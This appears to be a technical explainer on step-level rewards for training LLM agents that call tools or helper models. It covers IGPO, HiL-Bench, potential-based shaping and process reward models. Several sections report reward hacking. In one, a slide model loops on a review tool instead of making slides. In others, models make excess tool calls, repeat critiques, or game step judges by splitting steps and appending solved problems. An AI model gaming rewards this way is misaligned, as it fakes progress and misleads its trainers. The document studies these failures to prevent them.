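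A simpler estimate uses the policy's own probability of writing the correct answer. This is the idea of IGPO, a training method for search agents from 2025. As *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it, the credit for each turn is

P(correct answer after the turn) − P(correct answer before it).

If the probability of "Canada" rises from 0.05 to 0.90 when the helper replies, the request gets a credit of 0.85. Asking who directed the film would barely change the probability, so it would earn close to nothing. The trainer needs the correct answer, but only one extra pass through the model per turn. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) instead describes IGPO as rewarding the change in the logarithm of the chance of success. That version needs a reliable way to estimate that chance at every turn.

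This measure suits short answers best because it rewards a reply for making one particular wording more likely, much as exact match accepts only certain wordings. It can also undervalue an early request whose benefit appears only after more reasoning. For example, learning that a physics problem requires a certain formula may not make the final number more likely until the policy has done the calculation.

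*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which partly finished searches to continue, so that more of a fixed budget goes to promising ones. *CIGPO* (2026) adapts IGPO's credit assignment to agents that read evidence over several turns.

### What each design needs

The table compares the work required for eight attempts at one question with three requests in each, or 24 requests in all.

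| Source of the credit | What the trainer needs in advance | Extra work for 24 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's request for context | A helper that can recognize a vague request | None |
| List of known gaps | A complete list for every task | One comparison per request |
| Judge with rules about key steps | Evidence about which steps usually benefit | A judge reads all eight attempts |
| Policy's answer from memory | A judge that can compare two answers | 24 short answers and 24 comparisons |
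| Change in probability of the answer | The correct answer | 24 short passes through the policy |
| Trained predictor | Final results from many earlier attempts | A small calculation at each boundary |
| Matching points in other attempts | A setting where the same situation recurs | Almost none |
| One replay without each request | An environment that can be saved and restored | 24 partial attempts |
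| Ten replays with and ten without | The same | 480 partial attempts |

The signals that take the least compute leave out part of what makes a request worthwhile. Whether the helper asks for more context reflects only how clear the request was, and a fixed list or general rule doesn't account for what this policy can do alone. The policy's answer from memory reflects its own ability, but only on the narrow question it asked. Replays measure the benefit to the whole task, but few trainers have enough compute to run them for every request.

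For a small model that asks a large one for help, a trained predictor is probably the best compromise, because it reflects the policy's current ability and needs no labels for single steps. It still has to be accurate, since an error of 0.1 can reverse the decision on a request worth 0.05. Replaying a small sample of requests would reveal such errors. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) checks automatic scores against replays in ALFWorld and warns against reading too much into scores for single steps.

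## Can the rewards for single steps be gamed too?

Rewards for single steps can be gamed too, and the problem is older than language models. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, according to their account, which is quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example, in which a robot soccer player earns more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

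Driving toward the goal and touching the ball usually accompany success, but a program can do both without succeeding. The same is true of sending a well-formed request to a helper.

### Rewarding every right call

Dariani and colleagues used *recall* as the reward for the chemistry model that made 18.33 calls per question. Recall is the fraction of the needed tool calls that the model makes, so an extra call can raise it but never lower it. Only 20% of the model's calls were correct. The reward also gave nothing for a final answer, so the model had no reason to stop and write one.

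The F1 score combines recall with precision, which is k/n. If no call repeats another, it simplifies to

F1 = 2k / (n + m).

Making another call raises the expected F1 only if the chance that it is one of the needed calls still missing exceeds half the current F1. A policy that has made three of four needed calls and no others has an F1 of 0.86, so it should make another call only if that chance exceeds 43%. If the reward is recall alone, any chance above zero is enough.

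Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards based on F1, and all three stopped the excess calls. One compared only the sets of tool names, so it didn't penalize using the same tool again. Yet only 0.6% of calls repeated a tool, so a policy doesn't necessarily exploit every loophole in its reward.

The F1 reward still didn't depend on whether the final answer was correct. After a supervised warm-up, the Llama model answered 69.5% of questions correctly. Reinforcement learning with the F1 reward then raised its tool F1 from 94.8 to 95.9, but its share of correct answers fell to 64.0%. For two Qwen models, that share rose by 2.5 and 3 points at the same stage. With 200 test questions, chance could explain part of these changes, but the Llama result suggests that better scores for steps don't guarantee better answers.

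### A tool that always succeeds

*Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations with 14 tools. The step reward after each tool call was the change in a quality score that ranged from 0 to 1, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing the presentation earned a bonus of 0.1.

After 200 training steps, the model completed 95.8% of the test presentations, with an average quality of 0.72. After 1,000 steps, it used all 35 of its turns to call a tool that reviews the slides, and made no slides. The review tool reports success even when there is nothing to review, so the model earned a reward of 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total. A version saved after 300 steps took two useful actions and then used its other 33 turns to call the review tool.

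The loop was not the best policy even under this flawed reward. A finished presentation of the earlier quality would have earned about 1, made up of 0.72 for quality, 0.1 for finishing and about 0.2 for some 21 successful calls. But useful calls, unlike reviews, could fail, and the reward function used for the GRPO updates deducted 1 for a failed call and 2 for output that the software couldn't parse. If making a slide raises quality by 0.1 when it works and incurs a penalty of 1 when it fails, it loses reward on average once it fails more than about 9% of the time. In the training log, successful reviews scored 0, so avoiding penalties may have reinforced the loop more than the bonus did.

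Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame two other features of the training. Nothing penalized the policy for drifting far from the original model, and each GRPO group had only two attempts, so any difference in reward, however small, produced advantages of +1 and −1.

The average training reward rose from −0.95 at the start to about −0.1 after the collapse. The share of completed presentations fell from 95.8% at step 200 to zero at step 300. A trainer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress. Testing saved versions on the real task revealed the failure and let the researchers keep the good version from step 200.

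A small bonus for every well-formed request could create the same trap for a policy that can ask a helper. The helper nearly always replies, so even a pointless request would count as a success, while an attempt to solve the problem could fail.

### What the HiL-Bench reward encourages

The HiL-Bench training reward is harder to exploit because Trinh and colleagues deduct 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, against 0.3 for each one that targets a blocker. If a question has a chance *r* of being relevant and new, it earns on average

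0.3r − 0.1(1 − r) = 0.4r − 0.1,

which is positive when *r* is above 25%. The final bonus for the share of blockers found lowers the threshold further. In a task with five blockers, each one found adds another 0.2, so a question is worthwhile above 16.7%. With three blockers, the threshold is 13.6%.

By the formula above, another question improves Ask-F1, the benchmark's own measure, only if the chance that the question is relevant exceeds half the current score. A policy with an Ask-F1 of 80% should ask again only if that chance exceeds 40%, but the training reward encourages it to ask at 20%.

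The table scores five strategies on a task with five blockers. The last strategy is Trinh and colleagues' example of excessive asking. The last column shows a reward that deducts 0.1 for each bad question and gives nothing for good ones.

| Strategy | Ask-F1 | Training reward | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 questions, all relevant | 75% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 questions, all relevant | 100% | 2.5 | 0 |
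| 12 questions, 5 relevant | 59% | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| 50 questions, 4 relevant | 14.5% | −2.6 | −4.6 |

The training reward and Ask-F1 rank the same strategy first but order the others differently. Asking 12 questions that find every blocker gets a higher training reward but a lower Ask-F1 than asking three perfect questions that miss two blockers. Asking no questions also gets a higher training reward but a lower Ask-F1 than asking 50.

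Neither order is simply wrong. A HiL-Bench task can't be solved while any blocker remains, so the policy that asks 12 questions may succeed where the policy that asks three will fail. Seven wasted questions may be too many if a busy colleague has to answer them, but not if a cheap helper model does. But a trainer who uses this reward to get the behavior that Ask-F1 measures is training for something slightly different.

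A weak policy could also learn to stay silent. If only 10% of its questions are relevant, each question lowers the reward by an average of 0.04 in a task with five blockers. Trinh and colleagues give the final bonus only if the policy finds at least one blocker, which they describe as a safeguard against never asking. This condition has no effect, because the share of blockers found is already zero when the policy never asks. Good questions earn more than silence, and that gives the policy a reason to ask. Among the ten models they tested, the lowest share of relevant questions was 17%, on software tasks, where asking lowers the reward on average if that share is below about 15%. A smaller model could easily start below that threshold.

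The deduction for repeats closes a loophole in Ask-F1. Precision counts every question that targets a blocker as relevant, even if the policy has already resolved that blocker. Suppose a policy resolves four of five blockers with eight questions, half of them irrelevant, for an Ask-F1 of 62%. If it then asks 12 more questions that repeat its good ones, its precision rises from 50% to 80% and its Ask-F1 to 80%, although the repeats give it no new information. With the deduction, the training reward would fall from 1.6 to 0.4.

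### Penalties that silence avoids

A reward that only penalizes bad requests gives the same score to a policy that never asks and a policy that asks perfectly. Any request a real policy makes could be bad, so never asking is the safest way to get the maximum score.

Rewards for correct answers can outweigh this effect, but only when help improves accuracy enough. Zeng and colleagues deduct a full point when the helper has to ask for more context. Suppose a request raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 70%, but one request in four is too vague. Asking then earns 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 on average, less than the 0.50 for working alone, even before the ordinary penalty for interaction. Asking is worthwhile only if fewer than 20% of requests are too vague.

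A trainer can avoid this bias by also penalizing missed requests, as EdgeWise and HiPRAG do. Both need to detect when the policy should have made a request but didn't, which is usually harder than recognizing a bad request.

### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. A trainer first chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each situation *s* that says how promising it is. The reward added for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

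F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. This method is called *potential-based shaping*.

The reason it works is easiest to see without discounting, when γ is 1. Suppose an attempt passes through the situations s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The added rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

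All the middle terms cancel, so if the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). Every attempt at the same question starts from the same situation, so every attempt gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The terms also cancel with discounting. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential can be inaccurate and can even change during training, but that it must be zero at the end of tasks of finite length.

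In Klassen's bicycle example, each move has a reward of −1, and a naive bonus adds 3 for each move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so the bicycle can collect reward forever by repeating the two moves. With a potential that rises by 3 at each point along the way, moving back loses the 3 gained by moving forward, so the two moves earn −2, the same as without the bonus.

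Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, this is the only form that is safe in every task. With any other added reward, the trainer has to know more about the task to be sure that the best policy stays the same. The table applies this result to several rewards.

| Reward | Total over one attempt | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of chemistry calls | Share of needed calls made | No, and correct answers earn nothing |
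| Change in slide quality | Final quality minus starting quality | Not needed, since this is the outcome itself |
| 0.01 for each successful slide tool call | 0.01 × number of successful calls | No |
| HiL-Bench reward | Credit for blockers minus wasted questions | No, and solving the task earns nothing |
| Fixed price per request | −c × number of requests | No, by design |
| CARL's credit for segments | Final result minus first prediction | Yes |

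Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe their step reward as potential-based, but only the term for the change in quality is. The bonus for successful calls doesn't cancel out, and it is what makes the loop rewarding. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes such repeated bonuses, which favor longer attempts, from bonuses that a policy can earn only once. A one-time bonus, such as the 0.3 for each blocker in HiL-Bench, can't build up, but it can still change which attempts the policy favors.

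The penalty for each request is supposed to fail the test, because it is meant to change which policy is best. Trainers add it because the most accurate policy would ask too often. Each departure from the potential-based form should be judged by whether the trainer intended the change.

CARL, the method that predicts the chance of success before and after each search, passes the test. Its credits add up to the final result minus the first prediction, so a policy can't raise the total by adding searches. But CARL gives each segment only its own part of the total. If the predictor wrongly raises its estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 after a useless search, the search earns +0.6 and the later answer gets that much less credit. Training would reinforce that search until the predictor learned to correct its estimate.

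Potential-based shaping also does little when GRPO gives a whole attempt a single score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that the step terms then reduce to the potential of the final response. If that potential is zero, every attempt in the group receives the same constant, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average. If it isn't zero, it acts as an extra reward for certain responses, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Shaping can therefore help only if the training method gives different steps different credit.

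The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. The slide model settled into a loop that earned about a third of the reward for a finished presentation, so training can settle on a worse policy even when the reward has the right optimum.

### Rewarding steps only when the answer is right

A simpler safeguard is to withhold step rewards from failed attempts. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used this gate to train a model that compares two long answers and picks the better one. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it decides. Its reward is

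R = Y + Y × λ × T,

where *Y* is 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise, *T* is the score for choosing suitable tools, and λ is 0.5. A wrong choice earns nothing, however well the model searched.

Without the gate, the model searched excessively in both training and testing. Hu and colleagues suggest that it could earn substantial reward for a suitable search even when its final choice was wrong. With no reward for tools, the model wrote shorter responses, avoided searching and made less accurate choices. Doubling λ to 1 made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

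These results support gating, but the gate doesn't stop all unnecessary requests. Suppose the model is right with probability *p* without searching and *q* after a suitable search. With λ at 0.5, the expected reward is 1.5*q* with the search and *p* without it, so searching earns more whenever *q* is more than two-thirds of *p*. A model that is right 90% of the time alone would earn more by searching even if the search lowered its accuracy to 70%. If the helper is expensive, the trainer would have to penalize requests or give credit only for those the policy needed.

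Gating also removes some of the credit that step rewards are meant to give. If the policy asks the right question but misreads the reply, it gets no credit for the question. Without gating, the policy can get that credit, but it can also be rewarded for failing. Under Proof-of-Use, for example, a wrong answer with well-formed citations can earn a higher reward than a correct answer given without a call.

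### Precision, repeats and fading rewards

Adding a precision term fixed the chemistry model, but this works only if the scorer handles repeats correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human critiques. With recall as the reward, the model wrote too many critiques. With F1 and a learned reward model, the critique writer began repeating the same critique later in training, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the model that scored similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

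In the chemistry study, a program compared each call with a fixed list, and the strictest F1 version counted every repeat as an extra call. This check is possible when requests have a standard form. A policy that writes to another model can repeat a question in new words, so a scorer would have to compare meanings to detect the repeat.

Penalties for repetition should also cover actions other than the rewarded one. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents received 0.02 for each message they sent during certain phases, and they learned to send duplicates. They also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A policy that learns to send redundant requests to one helper might likewise start making redundant calls to tools whose use was never rewarded.

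Another option is to use step rewards early in training and then phase them out. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this approach in Kimi K2.5, where one model distributes work to others. The reward combines performance on the task with two extra terms, one for working in parallel and one for finishing subtasks. The weights of both extra terms fall to zero over training. According to the survey, without such precautions a coordinating model may create sub-agents that do no useful work, because parallelism earns a bonus.

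Fading out the bonus works poorly with ordinary GRPO. When all attempts in a group get the same final result, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the bonus's weight, just as it cancels out the size of the penalty for a request. A version of GRPO without this division lets the bonus fade gradually. Useless requests may remain even after the bonus is gone if nothing penalizes them.

### Exploiting learned judges of steps

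A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a solution. It can judge steps that no fixed list covers, but a policy can learn to get higher scores from it without reasoning better. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies using only scores from such models. The scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stagnated, and 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style. Some policies wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and others wrote so little that there was nothing to mark as wrong.

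*ScalePRM* (2025) found three other exploits:

- The policy appended an unrelated problem it had already solved. The judge scored that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test fell almost to zero.
- The policy split easy operations into many small steps, which raised the share of correct steps.
- The policy put its entire solution into one step, so that a single favorable verdict earned the full score.

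If three of four steps are correct, the score is 0.75. If the policy splits each correct step into five, 15 of 16 steps are correct and the score rises to 0.94, although the same mistake remains. The bonus in HiPRAG is also a share of good steps, so in theory it can be gamed the same way. If the bonus has a weight of 0.4, a correct attempt with three good steps out of four earns a reward of 1.3. Adding four trivial but correct steps from memory would raise it to 1.35.

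Training the judge better can delay the problem or change its form. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a judge trained on human labels with an unsupervised judge, trained without them. Policies exploited both, but took substantially longer to exploit the unsupervised judge. The paper also tested a third judge, trained on labels from the unsupervised judge. With this one, the policy no longer gave the trivial answers that had fooled the judge trained on human labels, but instead wrote the whole solution as one long step.

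The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, decided against process reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes their reasons: single steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained, which complicates the whole process. They trained the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format.

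Later evidence mostly supports their concern about reward hacking. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also concludes that models can game scores for steps more easily than scores for final answers, by writing long but empty steps. Deng and colleagues argue that judging single turns adds cost and makes reward hacking more likely, and that an outcome reward is enough for search agents once GRPO is stable. But ScalePRM reports that training with its step judge matched or beat training with known correct answers, so exploitation doesn't always cancel the benefit. Fixed rules don't fully prevent gaming either, since the chemistry and slide models exploited rewards for calls that no learned judge had scored.

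The objection about defining steps is weaker for requests than for reasoning. A request begins and ends with a marker, so the policy can't merge it with the rest of its solution. It can split a request only by making more requests, which the trainer can count and penalize. It is still hard to tell whether a request was useful, but the trainer can replay a sample of attempts with and without the request to check whether a judge has started to reward requests that don't help.
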